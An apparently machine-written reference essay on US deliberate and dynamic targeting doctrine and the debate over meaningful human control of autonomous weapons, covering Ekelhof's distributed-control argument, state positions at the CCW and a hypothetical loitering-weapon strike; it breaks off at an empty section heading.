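# Deliberate and Dynamic Targeting in the Debate on Autonomous Weapons

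## How US doctrine came to separate deliberate from dynamic targeting

Targeting, in military usage, means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching a weapon or other means to each. The US armed forces do this through a published staff procedure with two branches. Deliberate targeting handles targets that planners know about early enough to study, approve and assign before an operation begins. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for that, or that planners left out of the current round. Over the past decade, the distinction has also entered the debate on autonomous weapons. It bears on where in the process a human exercises judgment when a weapon picks its own target.

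An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Much of the discussion concerns "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people keep substantive control over the use of force. States and scholars still disagree about what this would require. Some look for control at the moment of attack, while others, notably the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, look for it in the long process, set out in targeting doctrine, that leads up to the attack.

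Doctrine describes how staffs ought to work. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*. Its September 2018 edition tells commanders to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Doctrine is good evidence of what the US military thinks a proper strike involves, but much weaker evidence of what happened in any particular strike.

### From "immediate" to "dynamic"

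The distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting is older than those terms. In the 1990s each service could watch the same battlefield with its own sensors, but each numbered targets differently, so two services might pursue the same missile launcher or endanger each other's troops. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Targeting* (1997), a manual that the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force adopted together, offered common procedures for "time-critical" targets on land and at sea. It already divided targets into planned and immediate. Planners knew that a planned target existed and had arranged fire against it, either for a set time or on call. They had not arranged fire against an immediate target, normally because someone had detected it too late for the regular targeting cycle.

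The manual states more clearly than some later texts that a target becomes time-critical because a commander designates it so. An enemy command vehicle that a passing aircraft spots by chance is only a target of opportunity, unless the commander has already made command vehicles a priority. A commander may also leave a bridge standing because it channels enemy movement in a useful direction, then designate it time-critical when closing the enemy's escape route becomes the aim.

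The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (Joint Publication 3-60, 2002) kept the terms "planned" and "immediate". According to the list of changes at the front of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (April 2007), the major categories became "deliberate" targeting, for managing planned targets, and "dynamic" targeting, for managing targets of opportunity. The chapter on the targeting process also gained a step-by-step treatment of dynamic targeting. The executive summary explains that lessons from recent operations had shown the need for a distinct focus on dynamic targeting, but it does not name the operations.

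Along with the vocabulary, doctrine changed what the adjectives described, from targets in 2002 to ways of working from 2007. A target could now pass from one way of working to the other. When plans changed and staff had to adjust a planned target, they could use dynamic targeting to manage the adjustment.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) came next, and the 2018 edition replaced it. None of the dozen changes listed in the 2018 edition affects the two categories. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a newer edition is now in force, because web access to current joint publications is limited to holders of a military access card, according to a doctrine chart dated 25 March (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025). Distribution of the detailed procedures is also restricted, including *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) from ALSSA, the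 successor to the centre that wrote the 1997 manual. Public argument about dynamic targeting therefore has to rely on the general doctrine and its alliance counterpart, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

### Who decides what in the six phases

Deliberate and dynamic targeting both take place within the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases, and staff may work on several phases at once. The joint force commander leads a force drawn from more than one service, and subordinate component commanders run its air, land, maritime and special operations parts.

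In phase 1, the joint force commander sets objectives and issues targeting guidance, based on strategic guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense. The targeting guidance includes priorities, the criteria for acquiring and identifying targets, the actions that forces may take, and which subordinates, if any, may validate targets on the commander's behalf. These decisions are the most general in the cycle and apply most widely, because they also cover strikes that nobody has yet thought of.

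Intelligence staff carry out most of phase 2, target development and prioritization. They study the enemy as a set of systems (air defence, fuel supply, communications), identify the important parts and open an electronic folder on each possible target. If a target looks easy to mistake for something else, or might serve civilians as well as soldiers, the commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' replies do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Validation is a firmer check, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fight) permit an attack. The target then goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. A separate no-strike list holds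 hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

Components nominate targets from these lists for a set period, usually the period covered by one air tasking order. Staff merge the nominations into a single ranked list and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out.

Phase 3 is capabilities analysis. Specialists called weaponeers work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired effect on each vulnerable part of the target. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. Their estimate informs the commander's decision but does not replace it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorizing a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the threshold for the theatre, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

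In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list. The text also mentions this approval under phase 2. Component planners assign forces to targets and issue the tasking orders. In phase 5 units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. Phase 6, combat assessment, covers what the strikes achieved, how the munitions performed and whether to attack again.

The staff judge advocate, the command's legal adviser, reviews the selection of targets and the assignment of forces, but the commander makes the decisions. The targeting cycle has no separate phase for military lawyers, who must be immediately available at every level of command.

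The air component's planning cycle shows most concretely when it is too late for deliberate targeting. Air planners usually work on at least five daily orders at once: one under assessment, one in execution, one in production for tomorrow, one in target development and attack planning for the day after, and one still at the level of objectives, 72 hours or more ahead. A target found this morning has missed the planning for today's order. If it cannot wait for a later order, it needs dynamic targeting, which normally takes place within the current 24-hour period.

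### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence that the military knows by its initials, F2T2EA. Its six steps can overlap or repeat.

*Find* begins when a sensor detects something that might matter. Staff then classify the detection. If it matches a target that planners have already developed, they confirm or alter the mission. It may instead call for dynamic targeting, or be able to wait for the deliberate process. If staff can't tell what it is, they keep searching. If it is not a target, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list.

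Operators identify the object in the *fix* step. They turn their sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay open to attack. The step should yield positive identification, which the doctrine ties to observable characteristics, namely what the object looks like, what signals it gives off, and whether it answers as friend or foe. Positive identification does not yet establish whether anyone may attack the object.

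During *track*, sensors keep the object in view. If they lose it, the crew has to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

Most of the remaining decisions fall in the fourth step, which has the confusing name *target*. Staff first validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, as they do for a planned target in phase 2. They then resolve any restrictions, make sure that no friendly forces are in the way, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and propose options. The step ends when someone with authority from the joint force commander or a component commander approves the engagement. The many requirements can make this step slow, so staff may start it before the earlier steps are finished.

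In *engage*, the order goes to the unit that will strike, which must receive and understand it. The unit's members also carry out combat identification, a further check that their understanding of the object is accurate enough to support the decision to fire. They continue this check throughout the engagement in case something changes. The legal appendix adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective. *Assess* is an initial check of the damage, which contributes to the fuller assessment in phase 6.

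Planned strikes also go through F2T2EA, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff label its diagram "Dynamic Targeting Steps". For planned strikes, according to the text, the steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", and sometimes lead to a change or a cancellation. When staff validate a planned target in the fourth step, they check whether an earlier judgment still holds, whereas for an unforeseen target they make that judgment for the first time, possibly in minutes.

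### Four types of target

Each branch covers two types of target. The examples here are illustrations.

| Type | Branch | What people have settled beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Deliberate | The target, the means and the time | A bridge that aircraft will strike at a fixed hour |
| On-call | Deliberate in planning, normally dynamic in execution | The target and the planned action, but no time | A mobile missile launcher that planners expect to appear |
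| Unscheduled | Dynamic | The target is on a list, but not among those chosen for this cycle | A supply depot that fell below the cut line |
| Unanticipated | Dynamic | General guidance only; the target is on no list | A convoy that nobody knew was there |

(The 2007 edition has "unplanned" where the 2018 edition has "unscheduled".)

On-call targets have features of both deliberate and dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint a similar episode from an artillery journal, although they do not label it. In September 2003 a US-led task force in Afghanistan had chosen a target in the Sami Ghar mountains and assigned signals intelligence, human sources and imagery to track it. Civil affairs teams had warned local people by radio to stay away from the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Imagery staff assessed the likely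 collateral damage, the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance, and the attack killed eight enemy fighters. People had chosen the target and done much of the work to protect civilians before that night, but the location, identification and clearance to fire came during it.

Strictly, the four types and the term "dynamic target" describe the state of the staff's planning, not the thing under attack. The 2018 text states that timing is the primary factor and that neither category is "indicative of the target to be engaged". A missile launcher in a known shelter can be a scheduled target, while another of the same model is an unanticipated target if it turns up where nobody expected it.

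Readers also tend to equate "time-sensitive" with "dynamic", partly because the doctrine is inconsistent. A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander has marked for immediate response, because it threatens friendly forces or civilians or offers a valuable and fleeting opportunity. Chapter I of the 2018 edition says that such targets "must" be engaged through dynamic targeting, while Chapter II allows either deliberate or dynamic targeting. Chapter II's version is better because it agrees with the 2002 edition, in which time-sensitive targets could be planned or immediate, and with the rest of the 2018 text, which requires staff to anticipate these targets fully and plan for them in advance. Most time-sensitive targets do not stay in one place, so dynamic targeting is the usual way to strike them, but not the only one.

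The line between deliberate and dynamic targeting is therefore a poor guide to how much human thought has gone into a strike. An unscheduled target counts as dynamic because it is not in the current plan, even though a board has already examined and validated it. In principle, every target comes from deliberate targeting except unanticipated ones. Those are the only targets for which people make every judgment about the particular target during execution.

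### What time pressure does to the standards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of diligence and rigor in target intelligence for both deliberate and dynamic targeting. In dynamic targeting, staff have to meet those standards quickly, and the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that staff may not characterize a target in as much detail before the strike as deliberate targeting would allow. They reconcile the two statements by defining a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to support the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Because this definition sets no fixed amount of intelligence, two officers could apply it in good faith to the same convoy and disagree, and the one with less time has more reason to call the evidence sufficient.

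Under the doctrine, success against time-sensitive targets depends on doing as much of the coordination and decision making as possible in advance, and rehearsing it. The joint force commander should explain how much risk is tolerable clearly enough for an officer on the scene to act on it when there is no time to ask. In a major campaign, the commander may accept more danger to civilians to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a small contingency operation the same danger may call for slower and more detailed coordination. Authority to strike should sit with whichever command post has the best information and direct contact with the crews.

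Software also speeds up targeting. In an appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs urge commanders to automate steps of the cycle where possible, in both deliberate and dynamic targeting, but warn that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". They are referring to databases, target folders and weapon-matching programs, and they worry about practical errors, such as an officer acting on expired weather data without knowing that no specialist had looked at it.

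Equipment can also shorten the sequence. If the system that detects and identifies a target can also attack it, find and fix may happen almost together, and the target and engage steps may follow with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The text gives the example of an aircraft with both sensors and weapons, which may be able to complete the whole sequence from find to assess. Validation and approval are still required before an attack, but the passage sets no minimum for either, and a weapon that loiters and chooses a target after launch would leave less opportunity for both than the aircraft does.

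## Ekelhof's argument that control lies in the targeting process, 2015 to 2019

In *NATO's targeting process*, written for a NATO volume aimed at defence policymakers, Mark Roorda (2015) argued that the law of armed conflict governs the effects of a decision to attack. On this reading, forces must attack only military objectives and must hold back if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, but no rule requires the weapon itself to make those judgments. The weapon need only suit the situation in which someone proposes to use it. Roorda thought much of the early debate on autonomous weapons applied the wrong test by focusing on what the machines could do, above all whether software could tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain.

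This puts great weight on one human decision, made at the last moment when people can still influence the violence that follows. For a sniper, that moment is the trigger pull. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming stops being possible. For a machine programmed to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area, it comes at launch, even though the machine fires only later, when its sensors detect something that matches its database.

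Whoever makes that decision needs to know the situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, the quality of the intelligence, the legal and operational requirements, and what might change before the weapon acts. If doubts remain, the commander can shrink the area, shorten the time, name more specific targets, warn civilians or pick another weapon. Roorda also lists limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting as a safeguard, which suggests that Roorda saw dynamic targeting as harder to keep within the law than deliberate targeting.

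Roorda concluded that autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations, provided that states followed steps like NATO's and people kept the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapons. Roorda also points out that the more sophisticated the weapon, the more tightly a commander may want to restrict it, because its behaviour is harder to foresee. Roorda suspected that "meaningful human control" was redundant, since existing law and good procedure already required the same things. *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, a later legal treatise from the University of Amsterdam, also uses existing targeting frameworks to show field commanders how to keep such weapons within the law.

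### Redrawing the loop

Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, commented on Roorda's chapter before it appeared, and in the same year published an article in Dutch on autonomous weapons. In March 2016 she spoke near Geneva at a meeting of experts and officials from twenty states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, held the meeting and included her talk in its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). In April she made the same argument to states at the CCW. Her slides are available as Ekelhof (2016), *Human control in the targeting process*.

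People in the debate often sort weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" (the machine stops and waits for a person to act), "on the loop" (a supervisor can step in) or "out of the loop" (nobody can step in). Ekelhof objected that speakers do not always say what the loop is. She proposed that it mean the whole process by which militaries plan, carry out and assess missions.

Ekelhof's test case was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that its users program to find and attack hostile radars within a set area. After activating it, they cannot intervene in its choice of target. Ekelhof accepted that people had no direct control over that choice, but denied that they had lost control of the weapon. Before launch, people had set the goals, gathered the intelligence, selected and developed targets, chosen the Harpy, and decided where and for how long it could operate. She therefore concluded that the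 weapon was "not truly autonomous in the overall targeting process".

Richard Moyes, speaking for the campaign group Article 36, gave a competing account at the same meeting. The group had called on states to recognize the need for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and Moyes considered the words "individual attacks" the most important. The law requires people to make certain judgments about each attack, and he feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of "an attack" until one approval covered many strikes that nobody had considered separately.

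Ekelhof and Moyes largely agreed on the means of control, such as limits on area and time and good information about the target and its surroundings, but they measured control differently. If a commander let a Harpy search a much larger area for many more hours, every planning step on Ekelhof's list could still take place. Moyes would say that control had shrunk, because people could foresee less of what the weapon would meet. Ekelhof did not think the planning process guaranteed control. She told the meeting to take seriously the possibility that machines would come to dominate the process, and added that people also exercise control in weapon design and legal review.

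### From autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting

By 2018 Ekelhof's evidence extended well beyond doctrine. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs had commissioned her research, and she had attended targeting courses and conferences, taken part in wargames and observed exercises. She had also interviewed or spoken informally with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, weaponeers, pilots and other operators, legal advisers and commanders. In April 2018 she moderated a CCW session on military doctrine and operations, which aimed to make targeting practice more transparent, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018).

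Ekelhof's access gives her account detail that doctrine lacks, though outsiders can check only part of it. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the Dutch defence ministry cleared the material for release. The interviewees were also describing and defending their own profession, although several were frank about its failings.

The main statement of the argument is Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

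1. The ICRC and most others in the debate treat the selection and attack of targets as the "critical functions", and look for those functions in the weapon.
2. In a planned operation, however, staff select targets over several phases of the cycle, and above all in phase 2, target development. They normally turn to the choice of weapon in phase 3.
3. Decisions made in phase 2 can settle what forces will attack, without any direct connection to a weapon.
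4. People can therefore exercise control, or lose it, at many points before anyone launches anything.

Human control therefore has to be judged over the whole targeting process, and the debate should focus more on autonomous targeting than on autonomous weapons.

Most of the evidence concerns the second premise. In NATO, selection starts above the military commander. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or military supplies. Staff then analyse the enemy's systems, which can take months. An oil refinery shows why, since a bomb in the wrong place might start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant for good. As one targeteer told Ekelhof, "you buy what you break". Working groups review the proposed targets several times before a board with legal, political and military advisers puts them to the commander.

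Staff do not always choose the target before the weapon. Roorda had noted that when weapons are scarce, staff quite often choose targets to suit the weapons they have. Ekelhof herself reports that the prioritized list produced in phase 2 already includes a proposed means of attack, and that target development continues into later phases. These points do little to weaken the conclusion that control lies in the targeting process, since people still make the decisions, and make them early.

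The word "select" causes more trouble. In its definition of an autonomous weapon, the ICRC explains "select" as to search for or detect, identify, track and select. That resembles the find, fix and track steps of a strike more than a planning staff's months of study. Ekelhof was aware of the mismatch, and remarked in a note that most references to targeting in the international debate are really about target recognition. The difference hardly matters when the target is a known bridge, because the staff have picked that specific bridge. It does matter with the Harpy, because people select a kind of radar and an area, and the weapon selects the individual radar. Ekelhof shows convincingly that people do a great deal of selecting, but it does not follow that they have done the particular selecting that worries the ICRC.

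The ICRC's definition, which Ekelhof adopted for her 2016 talk, was already in dispute at that meeting. The ICRC deliberately chose a broad definition because a weapon raises the same questions whether people call it automated or autonomous: whether it can attack lawfully in the circumstances for which its users intend it, whether anyone could be held responsible for a violation, and whether it is ethical to let it choose targets. Some participants found the definition too broad to be a basis for regulation because it includes existing weapons that states regard as lawful. One speaker accepted that selecting and attacking targets were critical functions, but argued that the human role elsewhere in targeting also affects whether a weapon is legally acceptable. Ekelhof's view is similar but goes further, locating the critical functions outside the weapon.

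### Software that never fires

If people can lose control long before launch, unarmed software can matter as much as an armed machine. Ekelhof argues that programs which determine what analysts see, and how they picture the battlefield, "can be just as influential, potentially even more so". A program might sort through surveillance data and show an operator only a fraction of it. It might attach labels such as "combatant" or "hostile intent", which a tired analyst could accept too readily or learn to distrust. It might also propose particular targets. A person would still approve each attack, but would base that decision on a picture of the battlefield that the software had helped to make.

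One Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She does not vouch for the figure, but it helps explain why she expected automation to reach targeting first through intelligence, where Project Maven was already introducing software to process drone video. The general danger is that a decision at one step limits the choices open to people at later steps. She also expected gains, because good software might reveal connections that people would miss, giving them a better understanding and therefore more control.

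Ekelhof supported the argument that the process matters more than the platform with research on armed drones by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization. Drones have good sensors and time to watch, which should help protect civilians. The researchers nevertheless found that drones had increased the risk to civilians where the military failed to deal with other factors in the targeting process, and that reducing casualties depended on the whole process, including training and planning. Because people fly these drones, the finding is not direct evidence about autonomy, but it supports the claim that examining the weapon alone is a poor way to judge how safely a military will use it.

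### A planned strike in cloud and rain

Ekelhof's best-known example is a case of deliberate targeting that involves no autonomous weapon. It comes from *Autonomous weapons*, a blog post that the ICRC published in August 2018, in which Ekelhof spoke only for herself. A manned F-16 sets out on an overcast night, in heavy rain, to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use GPS to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

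Before take-off the pilot receives a target package that other people have produced. It describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim point, the recommended number and type of weapons, and the weather forecast. It also includes an estimate that the risk of collateral damage is low, as long as the attackers take the precautions already laid down.

The pilot then goes through the F2T2EA steps. *Find* is mostly navigation, since the coordinates are already in the system and the pilot only has to fly within the bombs' range of the compound. At the *fix* step, on a night like this, the pilot typically does not see the target and relies instead on the aircraft's systems, the bombs' guidance and the checks that staff made at headquarters. *Track* involves very little, because a compound does not move.

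The pilot also has little to do in the *Target* step, which involves most of the legal work, because intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted and validated the compound. The pilot loads the coordinates and the angle, course and speed of impact. As the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, the pilot may well have permission to strike without calling tactical command again.

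In the *engage* phase, a computer in the bomb indicates the best moment for release and the pilot presses a switch, an action aircrews call "pickling". The bomb then steers itself. In the *assess* phase, the pilot may be able to report little more than that the bombs hit, and others will have to collect any further information. The pilot has not gathered intelligence about the compound or carried out a legal analysis at any point.

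Ekelhof found little published work on what aircrew do at this level and drew most of the detail from interviews. The example also depends a good deal on the weather. On a clear night, the pilot might see the compound and notice that something was wrong. Under cloud, someone else with a better view has to bear most of the duty to call off an attack when the target turns out to be unlawful, and the example includes no such person.

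Ekelhof gives arguments on both sides of whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. One argument against is that pressing a switch when a computer suggests it is hardly an informed and conscious decision. She quotes Article 36's objection that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The argument in favour is that the pilot releases a particular weapon at a known target and anticipates its effect. This argument assumes the pilot's briefing was good enough to support a belief that the strike is lawful.

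She then says this is probably the wrong question and asks instead how the military organization as a whole can or cannot ensure meaningful human control over critical targeting decisions. Her answer is distributed control, "spread across a range of individuals (and sometimes technologies)" working in different phases of the targeting cycle. Ekelhof thinks meaningful human control could still mark the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, but only if people apply it to the whole distributed process. She also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of current practice could weaken existing law.

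The F-16 case reveals a conflict between the belief that today's manned strikes are under meaningful human control and the belief that such control consists in what the operator knows and decides. Ekelhof rejects the second belief, but a critic could keep it and conclude that some routine strikes already lack meaningful human control.

The F-16 strike is less of a problem for Article 36's position than the quotation suggests. Moyes had accepted in 2016 that the information behind an attack may come from a wider system of people and machines, as long as it is brought together at some point in an informed human judgment. In the F-16 strike, this arguably happens when the commander approves the compound as a target. The bomb also goes to a place that a person chose. The example shows how little the last human in the chain may do, but it doesn't show who is in control when a weapon finds its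 own target. Ekelhof's Harpy example is more relevant to that question.

Ekelhof developed the position further in academic work. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she again examined meaningful human control in operational practice and concluded that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*, followed in December 2019.

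### How far the argument reaches

Ekelhof works mainly from NATO's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, but this is only a small obstacle to applying her argument to the United States. Although the number of phases varies between doctrines, she regards the steps as essentially the same, and NATO's six phases closely match the American ones. A larger limitation is that her evidence describes Western, and mostly American, practice. She left out Chinese and Russian developments for lack of reliable sources. If a state has no comparable process, or skips it under pressure, there is less control to distribute.

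She also excludes weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming fire, such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile, because forces acting in self-defence do not go through an elaborate targeting process. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of targeting, but it leaves out some of the oldest and most familiar weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves.

The most important gap in Ekelhof's argument is dynamic targeting. In a note to the 2018 article, Ekelhof writes that it "focuses primarily on deliberate targeting, but in large part also applies to dynamic targeting", because the steps are the same but faster. Ekelhof also acknowledges there that autonomous technologies raise distinct issues in dynamic targeting, and leaves them for a possible later piece. Neither the 2016 talk nor either of the two 2018 publications follows a dynamic strike from beginning to end.

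Some of Ekelhof's own findings show that deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in more than speed. NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. When that happens, she writes, forces end up mainly reacting to events they did not anticipate, and targeting can turn into a game of Whac-A-Mole. Much of her argument relies on the long phase 2, which is the part that has run short in such cases.

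According to her blog post, a pilot who takes off on a dynamic mission may know only the coordinates of an area and the hours to spend there. When a target appears, the pilot gets a briefing in the air with only the information needed for an effective attack, and may not learn what kind of target it is or why it matters. Ekelhof holds that control is distributed in these strikes too, and that the strategy, the law and the rules of engagement apply to them equally. But the pilot over the compound could rely on a file that other people had spent weeks or months preparing, and no such file exists for an unanticipated target.

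## Whether the argument holds for dynamic targeting: states and critics, 2016 to 2023

Ekelhof left dynamic targeting for later work. Without waiting for it, several governments adopted the view between 2016 and 2019 that people control a weapon through the long process around its use. They seldom distinguished planned targets from targets of opportunity.

### The "wider loop" and its relatives

The Dutch version of the argument began with *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), a report by two government advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee of experts on public international law. Drawing on Roorda, the report distinguished a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a particular target, from a wider loop of human decisions about objectives, weapons and deployment. The government agreed in March 2016, as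 Zwanenburg and van Amstel (2017) report in *The Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch practice. In its view, people remained in the wider loop even if nobody could stop the weapon after launch, because a person had decided to deploy it and others had set its targeting criteria. The Netherlands (2019) told the CCW's expert group that the targeting process lets people make the assessments the law requires, and that existing law was therefore enough.

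The advisers had attached conditions to this. They thought control was stronger when a weapon had a narrow task, a predictable setting, a short mission and little mobility. They also repeated Article 36's warning that a weapon that recognizes vehicles by heat and shape might attack a school bus in a populated area.

In 2022 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers told parliament that they would now support a ban on fully autonomous weapons (Hoekstra and Ollongren 2022). They saw criteria such as the type of target, the duration of use and the area as a good basis for regulating other autonomous weapons. The change may be smaller than it looks, because in 2015 the advisers had reserved "fully autonomous" for a machine that would run the whole targeting process, including the choice of objective, and they doubted that any state would want one. A ban based on that definition would not cover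 the Harpy. The ministers warned that too narrow a definition would leave the ban without practical effect. The Netherlands went on to support a legally binding document in its *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva* (2023).

Britain and Australia described control as spread over a weapon's whole life. In April 2018 the chair of the expert group drew a diagram of the stages at which people deal with a weapon, from research through testing and deployment to use. Britain's paper that August, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, added national policy at the start and damage assessment and lessons learned at the end, according to *CCW Report*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks. In a later statement, *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, Britain argued that a binding instrument could not adequately reduce the risks, and preferred that states share good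 practice.

The "system of control" that Australia presented in 2019 has nine stages, from government strategy to evaluation after the action. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, compares it to the controls on a soldier's rifle. Officials decide to buy the rifle, testers check it, instructors train the soldier, and commanders restrict when the soldier may fire. Under this approach, a weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after deployment. Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, adds that planners could build in a rule against striking whenever the factors that decide proportionality cannot be properly assessed. Sanders also sees two dangers. A state can adopt the system without doing anything new, because it largely redescribes what a modern military already does. And with so many people involved, each may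 assume that someone else is ensuring compliance with the law.

### The American case for judgment

The United States objected to the word "control". In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it asked instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. It is also possible to exercise a good deal of judgment without steering the weapon, by deciding where, when and against what it may act. The appropriate level varies, and the United States thought less human involvement might be better for ship defences such as Phalanx.

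They gave two examples of simple machines that people could use lawfully. One operates only inside an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery might shell the same ground. The other looks for signals that civilian objects do not emit, such as those of an enemy radar. A hunt for mobile missile launchers fits neither example well, because the search area may include farms and public roads, and a launcher under a tarpaulin can look like any other heavy lorry.

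A passage on "unintended engagements" is more relevant to the difficulty. Even an attack on an authorized target may count as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since the authorization, for instance because of a ceasefire. Under the Pentagon policy then in force, a weapon had to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, stop, or request further human input.

The Pentagon first issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The U.S. Department of Defense's revised *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) kept the phrase about appropriate judgment. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to update the directive. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says the update was due within 90 days and was meant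 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had endorsed a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by statute.

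### A loitering weapon over a valley

The example below follows a single imaginary strike from beginning to end, which the Dutch and American statements do not do. The example applies the 2018 American doctrine but does not come from it.

An enemy brigade has missile launchers mounted on lorries, and intelligence staff expect some of them to hide in a valley. A unit releases a loitering weapon, which circles over an area while it searches, and nobody can contact it after release. It is programmed to search an area of ten by ten kilometres for three hours and attack the first object that matches a stored description of the launcher.

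By then, the commander has made launchers a priority. Staff have studied this type of launcher, confirmed that it is a lawful military objective and approved the description. Weaponeers have chosen the weapon, and others have estimated the likely harm to civilians, though only for the valley as a whole, because nobody knows where in it the weapon will strike. The commander has approved the area and the hours. The table compares what happens next with two strikes by crewed aircraft.

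| Step | Scheduled strike on a launcher in a known shelter | Crewed aircraft against an unexpected launcher | Loitering weapon over the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The crew flies to coordinates that staff chose earlier | An operator notices a vehicle on a sensor | The weapon detects a vehicle |
| Fix | The crew confirms the location, by eye or by instrument | People identify the vehicle and establish its position | Software compares the vehicle with the stored description |
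| Track | The shelter stays where it is | The crew keeps the vehicle in view | The weapon keeps the vehicle in view |
| Target | Staff check that their earlier judgments still hold | Staff validate the target and estimate civilian harm for the first time, and someone with authority approves | Nobody validates or approves this vehicle; the weapon applies its programmed limits |
| Engage | The crew attacks, or calls off the attack if something has changed | The crew attacks or calls off the attack | The weapon attacks, and nobody can call it off |
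| Assess | People assess the damage | People assess the damage | People assess the damage, if another sensor saw it |

The machine takes over most of the sequence, but the biggest change is in the fourth step. In both crewed strikes, people judge the particular launcher, whereas with the loitering weapon they judge only launchers in general.

If staff had good reason to expect launchers in the valley, the nearest category is the on-call target, for which the action is planned but the time is left open. The resemblance is stronger if analysts have followed three particular launchers into the valley than if they merely think it a likely hiding place. However, forces normally strike on-call targets through dynamic targeting, so someone checks the target when it appears, as the gunship crew did at Sami Ghar, whereas the loitering weapon carries out the plan without this check.

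Now suppose those launchers have left, and the weapon finds one from another brigade that nobody knew was in the region. This is an unanticipated target, for which the doctrine expects people to make every particular judgment during execution, but here nobody does. The strike is not deliberate, because nobody selected that launcher in advance, and it does not follow the steps of dynamic targeting either, because nobody validates or approves the target when it appears. The categories depend on what the staff know and have planned, but the weapon responds only to what its sensors detect, so it behaves as it would with an expected launcher.

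A worse surprise would be a launcher next to a clinic, a crew that is surrendering, or a vehicle that turns out to be a mobile crane. An estimate for the whole valley cannot settle any of these cases. If the designers add a data link and require a person to approve each attack, that person can make the missing judgment, and the weapon becomes much more like the crewed aircraft.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's sliding scale

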